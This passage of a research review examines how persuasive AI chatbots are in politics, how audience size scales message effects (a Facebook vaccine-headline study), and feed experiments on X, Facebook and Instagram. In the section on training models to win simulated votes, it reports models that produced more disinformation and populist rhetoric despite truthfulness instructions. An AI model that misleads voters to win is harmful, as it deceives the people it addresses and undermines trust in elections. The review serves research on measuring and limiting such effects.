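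*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders on ten UK policy issues. Relative to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something nonpolitical, ordinary survey workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the two experiments that included debaters, the AI models moved opinions by 13.9 points.

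Forty-three of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

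A developer could impose a similar limit on political replies without judging their content. It would have reduced the effect here by about 4 points, leaving nearly 10 points. It would also make a chatbot worse at explaining a complicated ballot measure to someone who asked for details.

### When opinions and actions come apart

Elections depend on actions, such as voting or joining a protest against the result. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment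 and 19.7 in the second.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the fewest signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and a strategy that combined all the others added 23.7.

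Opinions also changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had already supported it.

Suppose a developer built a harm score that predicted how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. It would score a conversation full of facts higher than one that helped an existing supporter plan what to do next, although the second kind produced more signatures. If a losing candidate's supporters already believed that officials had rigged the count, a model could help get them to protest in the streets without changing anyone's opinion.

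That is a reason to distrust rankings based on opinion change, but the evidence does not show that opinions and actions are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation harder to detect. On average, the conversations increased both signatures and support for the petitions. Signing a petition, however, takes much less effort than attending a protest.

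Some scores are even further removed from behavior because they measure how persuasive a text seems. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticize OpenAI for assessing the political persuasiveness of its o1 model mainly by asking raters how persuasive its messages were. They cite research showing that such ratings rarely correlate with how much a message changes people's attitudes. A grader that estimates a draft's persuasiveness could have the same problem.

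### Training models to win simulated votes

Campaigns have an incentive to keep whatever wording wins votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this incentive with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote two campaign statements from each real candidate's biography. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty voters with different personal profiles, who chose between the two statements. El and Zou then trained the model further on the winning statements. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.

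After the second version of the training, Llama's statements won 54.9% of votes against the untrained model's, where 50% would be a tie. The share of statements containing disinformation, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, even though the model was instructed to be truthful. The share with populist rhetoric rose from 23.0% to 25.0%.

The paper's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Qwen gained 2.4 points in votes with the simpler training. Its disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.0% of statements, so the 22.3% is a relative increase.

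The simulated voters were also a poor substitute for an electorate. All twenty ran on the same model, so they may have shared preferences that real voters don't. They chose between two statements for the same candidate, so each "vote" was a preference for one text over another. El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, but those texts were product descriptions. On a social media task, the same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts.

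The 2025 UK experiments give better evidence that training for persuasion can make a model less accurate, because real people did the judging. Choosing the replies with the highest predicted effect made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. An output check could catch some of the extra false claims, but not the extra populism, which developers' rules generally allow.

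### From paid participants to voters

The researchers paid people to take part, and the conversations required sustained attention, lasting a median of 14 minutes in the study with the debaters. Participants in the 2025 UK experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they averaged seven. Many seem to have found the conversations interesting, but voters who never signed up for an online survey might not.

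Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Transcripts suggested that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than the survey participants. Nature Asia notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is another reason that effects outside the experiment may differ.

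Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots each week, so the developers don't have to recruit an audience. But they don't normally instruct their chatbots to win an argument about a candidate, as the researchers did. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a campaign could do with a model than of what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about politics.

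Much of the effect also fades:

| Study | Outcome | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policy opinions, after talking to GPT-4o | Full effect | 36–42% of it after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Candidate preference | 2–3 points in the US | About a third after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
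| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 points | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |

A conversation in the last week of a campaign should therefore matter more than one in the spring. The 1.9-point effect that remained after 5 to 10 months is still notable for a single conversation, though the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3. These figures don't measure the effect of talking to the same chatbot every week.

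Opposing messages should weaken the effects further. The experiments tested the model's arguments without any opposing reply, but Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters encounter many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them.

Campaigns will use chatbots only if their cost compares well with that of other ways of reaching voters. Chen and colleagues estimated that an advertising campaign pays $100 for each person it persuades. They started with a survey experiment in which a video raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. They then asked 12 experts how much of such an effect would survive in the real world, where ads get less attention. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which gives an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. At $50 per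 thousand views, that costs $100.

Getting someone to talk to the chatbot cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how the researchers recruited them. If each conversation raises support by the full 5 points, persuading one person costs $48 to $74, apparently less than it costs through advertising.

The comparison depends heavily on the discount, which Chen and colleagues applied only to the ads. With the experts' median of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the same discount applied to both, chatbots would cost roughly 50 to 75 times as much as ads. People who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably more attentive than people waiting for an ad to finish, so the discount for chatbots should be smaller, but nobody has measured it. Both calculations also count people who came to support a policy, which is not the same as gaining their votes.

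Getting large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot is a further obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. However, their chatbots ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may be more persuasive.

The same uncertainty affects any limit on total harm. If between 1% and 60% of a 5-point effect persists outside the laboratory, d is between 0.05 and 3 points. The upper limit for the earlier example of 200 million conversations could then be anywhere from 100,000 to 6 million votes.

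### Why a truthfulness check does not limit persuasion

A check that blocked every false claim would leave most of the persuasion in place. In the 2025 UK experiments, a version of Llama instructed to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

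By a rough calculation, a truthfulness check might do little to reduce persuasion. Across the persuasion strategies in the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which about 0.9 were inaccurate, so removing the inaccurate ones would reduce the average effect of 9.4 points by about 0.3. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims, of which about 6.6 were inaccurate, and removing those would reduce the effect of 15.9 points by about 2. This calculation assumes that the correlation is causal, and it may overstate the check's effect because a model could replace each false claim with a true one.

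David Rand, a senior author of both the Lin study and the 2025 UK study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", as in the earlier example of the spoiled ballots. And when a model helps a supporter plan to sign a petition or attend a protest, there may be no factual claim to check.

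Even a perfect truthfulness check could affect the left and the right differently. Vargiu and Nai report that in every country Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones. A check would therefore block more of the arguments for right-leaning candidates. Each refusal would be justified, but a right-leaning voter who saw only the refusals might reasonably wonder why they kept happening.

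It isn't clear that developers should limit persuasion itself. Someone who changes their mind after hearing accurate and fairly chosen facts is better informed. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue in the 2026 study, whether AI persuasion helps or harms depends partly on what it replaces, and much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. A truthfulness check can make AI persuasion more accurate. To limit how far opinions move, a developer would also have to restrict true arguments, and would need a reason why voters shouldn't hear them.

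## Estimates that multiply a message's effect by its audience

The experiments on AI persuasion measure how a message or conversation affects the person exposed to it. To estimate the effect on a population, researchers also need to know how many people were exposed. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) used both kinds of data to estimate how much links on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. The result is not evidence about elections, but researchers could use the same method to estimate how AI outputs affect trust in a vote count.

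### From 130 headlines to 233 million users

The method estimates a message's impact by multiplying the number of people who see it by its average effect on them.

In the first experiment, 8,603 Americans reported their willingness to take the vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine stories that fact-checkers had debunked. A single debunked story lowered vaccination intentions by an average of 1.5 percentage points, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. The effect did not differ significantly by age, gender, party or initial willingness, but it varied a lot between stories, and falsehood alone did not make a story effective.

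The second experiment used 90 widely shared vaccine articles and 10,122 participants. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favored, and whether it implied that the vaccine helped or harmed a person's health. Only implied harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered vaccination intentions more on average, but falsity no longer predicted the effect once the researchers accounted for implied harm. Whether a headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one made no significant difference.

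The researchers then extended these results to 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021, about 100 for every headline they had tested. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how they used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict each link's effect from the 130 tested headlines. Too few people read each tested headline to measure its effect precisely; the second experiment had about 112 participants per article. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the general pattern that headlines implying harm lower vaccination intentions.

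Facebook supplied the view counts. The links received 2.7 billion views, or about 12 for each of its 233 million US users. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million, or 0.037 per user. Multiplying 0.037 by the average effect of 1.5 points gives a loss of 0.056 points per user, close to the 0.05 the researchers estimated with their model.

Other links encouraged skepticism about the vaccine without being flagged. Their estimated effect was 46 times as large, as CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota, reports:

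| | Flagged as misinformation | Unflagged but vaccine-skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Average effect when seen | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions per US Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

### Why the more persuasive links had the smaller total effect

The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story. Its headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine and that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating why. The story received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan notes that most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article.

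Suppose a check perfectly scored every link by how much one view lowered intentions. The flagged links would score higher on average than the unflagged ones, but blocking every flagged link would prevent only 0.05 of the combined 2.33 points, about 2%. The Tribune story alone would match the total effect of all the flagged links if each view lowered intentions by just 0.24 points, a sixth of the average for a debunked story.

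A platform could lower the threshold until the check also caught the Tribune story, but it would then block a lot of accurate reporting about vaccine safety. Jennifer Allen, the study's lead author, suggests that platforms review the accounts with the most followers first, which would take audience size into account in a way that a check on the text alone can't. She also suggests that they invest in tools such as X's Community Notes, which let users add context to posts. David Rand, a co-author, wants editors to ask whether a headline is likely to give readers a false impression.

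The researchers measured the 46-fold gap after Facebook's own checks had taken effect, so it doesn't show that those checks achieved little. Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, and MIT Sloan says in a separate article that platforms often remove fake news quickly. The Pulitzer Center attributes the gap in views partly to Facebook's efforts to curb the spread of flagged stories. The flagged links would have needed about 400 million views to match the total effect of the unflagged ones. It isn't clear how close they would have come without Facebook's intervention, since the researchers attribute their low view counts to some combination of that intervention and a small audience to begin with.

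Van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2024), in *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, agree that reach explains the result. But they define misinformation more broadly, to include manipulative content that contains some facts. On that definition, some of the stories that fact-checkers didn't flag were also misinformation. A broader category would be hard to enforce, though, because a newspaper that reports a real death and an official investigation isn't obviously manipulating anyone, even if the headline gives most readers the wrong idea.

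### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that effects add up, so five equally persuasive headlines lower a person's intentions five times as much as one. This assumption matters much more for the larger estimate. The smaller estimate covers flagged links, which got only one view for every 27 users, so most people can't have seen several. Some heavy users may have, because exposure to false news can be very concentrated. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) summarizes a study of Twitter before the 2020 US election in which 0.3% of a panel of registered voters shared 80% of the fake news.

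An average loss of 2.28 points is larger than the loss a single debunked story caused, so it must come from many people each seeing several skeptical stories. If the fifth headline has less effect than the first, 2.28 is too high, but the unflagged links probably still had the larger effect. If only the Tribune story had any effect, and each view came from a different person and lowered intentions by half a point, the loss would be 0.12 points per user, more than twice the estimate for all flagged links.

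A second assumption is that headlines work as well in a feed as in a survey. Researchers asked survey participants to look at a headline, but Facebook users can scroll past it. The discounts that experts gave Chen and colleagues were for video ads, not headlines, but they give a sense of the uncertainty. Multiplying the 2.28 points by the median discount of 14% gives 0.32, and the full range of 1% to 60% gives 0.02 to 1.4.

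The 46-fold ratio is more reliable than the total because it stays the same if both kinds of link lose the same share of their effect. It would change if, for instance, users ignored unfamiliar sites but paid attention to a newspaper they recognized.

The researchers also used people's intentions to get vaccinated as a proxy for whether they did. They estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the skeptical content. MIT Sloan describes the underlying analysis as exploratory, and Allen calls the figure a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). Since 2.28% of 233 million is 5.3 million people, the estimate implies that a little over half of the drop in intentions led to a drop in vaccinations.

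Some allowance of this kind is sensible, but its proper size is hard to know. Participants stated their intentions soon after seeing a headline. By the time they could get an appointment, they might have forgotten the headline, spoken to a doctor or received an instruction from their employer. If only 14% of the survey effect also carried over to a real feed, the estimate of 3 million would fall to 420,000. The experts' full range would put it between 30,000 and 1.8 million.

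The fourth assumption is that people do not influence one another. Facebook's view counts include the extra views a user creates by sharing a story, but not the conversations people have about it. The estimate could be too low if someone repeats the story at work, or too high if a relative who is a nurse talks them out of their worry. Elections have the same problem, and *Misinformed about misinformation* lists cues from people's communities among the reasons it is difficult to isolate social media's effect on voting.

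The 2.28-point estimate also covers only content that discouraged vaccination. Some of the other links presumably encouraged it, so the figure is not the net effect of everything Facebook users read about vaccines. VaccineNation describes the estimate as a lower bound because the data covered only links, not videos, photos or text posts. But that holds only if the effects per view are right. If most of a headline's effect disappears outside a survey, the true total could be below the estimate even with the missing posts included.

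### What an election version would need

Some election stories are much like the Tribune's. According to Allen, the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but its headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. In Scientific American, members of the research team point to the large audiences for Trump's repeated claims of election interference. Neither example comes with an estimate of how much it lowered trust in the election, so the calculation can't be completed.

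Researchers can't use the vaccine results to estimate an AI answer's effect on voters. COVID vaccines were new in early 2021, whereas many voters have supported the same party for years and may be harder to persuade. Implied harm to health predicted a vaccine headline's effect, but researchers would have to find out which feature of an AI answer, if any, predicts a loss of trust in the vote count.

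Such estimates would first require a sample of real AI outputs in which the answers people see most often are the most likely to be included. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates why. Across all its conditions combined, the models shifted people's political positions by 3.5 percentage points, but the large effect came from models instructed to argue for one side. Models that only discussed a topic had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Multiplying 3.5 points by every political conversation with a chatbot would therefore greatly overstate the total. However, an effect too small to matter in one conversation could still matter across 200 million conversations.

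Next, researchers would randomly assign people to see these outputs or neutral ones, and measure their vote choice or their confidence in the local and national counts. If they pooled many outputs, as the vaccine study pooled headlines, they wouldn't have to measure each one's effect precisely, but they would still need a very large trial if the average effect is tiny.

Finally, the estimate needs a count of how many people saw each kind of output. Developers and platforms hold these counts, and surveys are a rough substitute. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 US registered voters, 15% planned to seek political information from AI chatbots (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). A much larger share were likely to encounter AI-written summaries in Google Search.

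That difference in reach could matter more than a difference in persuasiveness. In the earlier example of a country with 100 million voters, suppose 15 million people each ask a chatbot four questions about the count, and each answer lowers their trust by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Another 60 million people each read ten search summaries, and each summary lowers their trust by 0.02 points. Across all voters, the chatbot lowers average trust by 0.06 points and the summaries lower it by 0.12. A check that correctly ranked outputs by their effect per view would score the chatbot's answers higher, although the summaries lower average trust twice as much.

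Research from 2025 and 2026 supplies some of the figures needed to make this kind of estimate for elections. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for AI-generated text and images on the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates for US office. Their dataset covers 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025, though not all of them had a website or an X account. Detectable AI content increased significantly over the period, often without disclosure, and challengers' campaigns produced more of it than incumbents' did. These findings measure supply, so a page that nobody visits counts as much as one that a whole district reads. They can also include accurate content that a campaign used AI to write.

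Chen and colleagues' framework, since published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, separates receiving a message from accepting it. For a month of YouTube ads, they multiply an estimated 42 million viewers by an effect of 0.05 percentage points to get 21,000 people persuaded. Their figure of 57,000 for the chatbot includes no discount for real-world conditions. If only 1% of the chatbot's effect survived in the real world, as they assumed for the ads, the figure would be 570. With the experts' median of 14%, it would be about 8,000.

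The effect seems likely to be somewhat smaller outside a study. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that participants may have seen the AI as more neutral because it was part of scientific research. The audience sizes are also less certain than those in the vaccine study, which used Facebook's counts of actual views. Chen and colleagues projected theirs from YouTube's advertising estimates and a small trial on Meta. Their totals estimate changes in support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, not changes in trust in elections.

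AI developers would also have to use the method differently from social media platforms. Facebook can see a post's audience growing and review the post once it becomes popular, but a chatbot's developer scores a draft before anyone has read it. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, but similar answers can reach many people, as when a million people ask whether officials threw away ballots and get much the same answer. To find the chatbot's equivalent of the Tribune story, a developer would have to group similar answers and count how many people received each kind.

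## Field experiments on whole social media feeds

Multiplying a message's effect by the size of its audience requires assumptions about repetition, attention and competing messages. Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by changing people's whole social media feeds for days or weeks and then asking about their attitudes. The results reflect the combined effect of similar posts, which may be much larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects, as well as the effect of any posts that contradict them.

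As in the persuasion experiments, researchers change the feeds of some randomly chosen users and compare their survey answers with everyone else's. Most of the posts come from other people, so these experiments don't measure the effects of AI outputs. But they are the most direct test of whether scoring items one at a time can change an attitude that matters to elections.

### Scoring posts for hostility

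In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a system that works much like an output check. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared on screen. A language model then counted how many of eight attitudes each political post expressed, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four qualified as hostile.

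The study lasted ten days, and for the first three everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added hostile posts to another's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed normal.

A day after the experiments ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 points colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the researchers had predicted, and short surveys inside the feed showed similar results during the week. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their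 use of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is the strongest evidence that scores on individual items can be linked to a societal measure. The language model scored the text of each post, and acting on those scores changed how people felt about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change was equivalent to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States.

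Removing nearly all the hostile posts for a week probably warmed feelings by no more than about 4 points on average. This upper limit applies only to Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer, agreed to install the extension and had feeds that were at least 5% political. Two-thirds of the participants were Democrats. The researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted beyond the following day, and the limit doesn't apply to trust in elections.

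It is also a limit for a whole category of posts, and dividing it among the individual posts gives inconsistent answers. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile before the changes began. The extension reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment (about 15 posts a day) and raised it by 23% in the other (about 4 posts a day). If every post had the same effect, the reduction should have had about four times the effect of the increase, but the two effects were similar in size. By this rough calculation, each post removed changed feelings by 0.02 points and each post added changed them by 0.09. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the true effects per post could be equal, but a developer looking for a value of d would not know which figure to use.

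A developer would also have to decide what to do with the posts that crossed the threshold, which made up a third of the political posts in participants' feeds. Blocking them would remove much ordinary partisan argument. The researchers only reordered posts, and team member Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that possible concerns about censorship made them careful not to remove any.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

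*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm that X itself used in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which included posts from accounts they didn't follow, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed.

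Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also worsened. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events.

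Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The group whose algorithm was switched off was about three times as large as the other, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result. Affective polarization did not change significantly in either direction.

The accounts people followed may explain why the effect was one-sided. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative political activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps the accounts it led them to follow.

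That explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers compared two groups that had chosen different feeds before the study, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how much control people wanted over what they saw.

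Although a shift to the right is not in itself a harm to elections, the experiment is relevant because the algorithm changed opinions by changing the mix of posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed. Posts from news outlets made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological feed. Checking posts one at a time could not detect either difference.

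The one-sided result also makes d harder to find. A company might try to measure a feature's effect by switching it off for some users. In this study, that test would have shown an effect close to zero, even though the feature had moved opinions when people first encountered it.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked together on the largest feed experiments during the 2020 US election. Meta could not block publication of the results.

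In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

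In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but made it show users less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw over the same three months, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization, among 23,377 users, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Another paper from the project, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshared posts amplify political news but don't detectably affect beliefs or opinions.

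Deactivation experiments go further by paying people to leave a platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

This study is especially useful because it measured something close to trust in elections. Participants rated how far they agreed with six statements, including that elections are free from fraud and from foreign influence. Leaving either platform had no significant effect on the combined score, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations. This puts an upper limit on how much access to Facebook lowered these users' trust during those weeks.

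The limit does not cover two important cases. Access did lower the score among people who used Facebook more than the median participant. The experiment also missed most of the "Stop the Steal" campaign against the result, because participants got their accounts back on November 4, the day after the election. Fewer than two in every thousand people invited to the Facebook study ended up in the main sample, and people who accept $150 to leave Facebook may differ from those who wouldn't.

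Leaving Facebook removes useful content along with harmful content. People who left became worse at recognizing real news events, but secondary analyses suggested that they were less likely to believe some false claims, including that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. A total effect near zero can therefore be the sum of effects in opposite directions.

Leaving Facebook appeared to lower Trump's share of the two-party vote within the sample by 1.16 percentage points, though the result fell just short of the study's threshold for statistical significance. Allcott and colleagues say the effect, if real, would be large enough to matter in a close election, but they caution against extrapolating it to the whole electorate without strong assumptions.

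Small effects can add up here too. A research brief from the Cato Institute describes a study of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which found that $1,000 of extra spending produced no more than 30 net votes. The brief concludes that the ads had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes. But if that rate held at any scale, $100 million could produce up to 3 million net votes. The real total should be much lower because of diminishing returns and opposing campaigns, but the limit per $1,000 isn't enough to show that it is.

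### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The control group used the algorithmic feed, so the changes altered the experiment's baseline.

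Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021. The experiment found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The correction should be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The two datasets also define untrustworthy sources differently.

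The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and Bagchi and colleagues do not show that the normal algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes. But the criticism weakens any claim that the experiment showed Facebook's usual algorithm does not cause polarization. The study by Nyhan and colleagues covered the same dates, so the emergency changes probably affected both of its groups. The criticism applies less to the deactivation study because that study ended just as the post-election period began.

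The dispute also shows that a company can change a live service partway through a study, even when researchers have published their plans in advance. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and year | Change | Length of change | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
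| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | No access | 5 weeks more than the control group | About 0.03 standard deviations lower, not significant |

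The most likely reason for the difference is that Piccardi and colleagues changed the kind of post they expected to cause hostility. The hostile posts they moved made up about a tenth of what their participants saw. On Facebook in 2020, political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and a little over half of that came from like-minded sources. Cutting political content from like-minded sources by a third would remove roughly one post in every 75, and many of the removed posts would not have been hostile.

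The studies also measured different things. The thermometer results from X in 2024 are ratings of the other party alone. Gauthier and colleagues combined feelings towards both parties with party loyalty, which is hard to change in seven weeks. Some of the results may not conflict. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 2-point change is 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out. The deactivation estimates are more precise, but leaving Facebook is a much broader change than seeing fewer hostile posts.

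Timing may also matter. In an earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterms, leaving Facebook reduced an overall index of political polarization. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving had less effect in 2020 because people were getting so much political information elsewhere. They also asked about different policy issues in 2020, which could explain part of the difference in results.

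A week-long study could understate a feed's effect if hostility takes longer to build up, or overstate it if the reaction fades as people get used to the new feed. In the 2024 study, participants shown more hostile posts felt angrier and sadder while using X, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment ended. The changes in how warmly participants felt towards the other party were still present a day later, but nobody knows how long they lasted.

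Changes in people's habits may last longer than changes in their feelings. The X users who followed new accounts kept seeing posts from them, and people who had left Facebook in 2020 still spent 23% less time on it than the control group after the payments ended. This could explain why adding exposure changed policy opinions on X but removing it did not. It doesn't explain why removing hostile posts in 2024 warmed people's feelings. Moving a post down the feed works even if the reader follows its author, but switching to the chronological feed still shows posts from the authors the reader follows.

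### When users influence each other

All these experiments compare one user with another, so they are subject to interference, which means that one person's exposure can change another person's outcome. Suppose everyone in a town rates the other party at 30. Giving someone a calmer feed raises their rating by 2 points. It rises by up to 4 more points as more of their friends get the calmer feed, because those friends share fewer angry posts and complain less over dinner.

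Researchers now give the calmer feed to a random half of the town. About half of each person's friends get it, so everyone gains 2 points through their friends. The treated half also gain 2 points directly, so they average 34 and the control group averages 32. The researchers therefore measure an effect of 2 points, but giving the whole town the calmer feed would raise the average by 6 points, from 30 to 36.

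The trial measured only a third of the effect because the control group had changed too. If the calmer feed affected people only through their friends, both groups would be at 32 and the trial would show no effect, even though everyone had changed.

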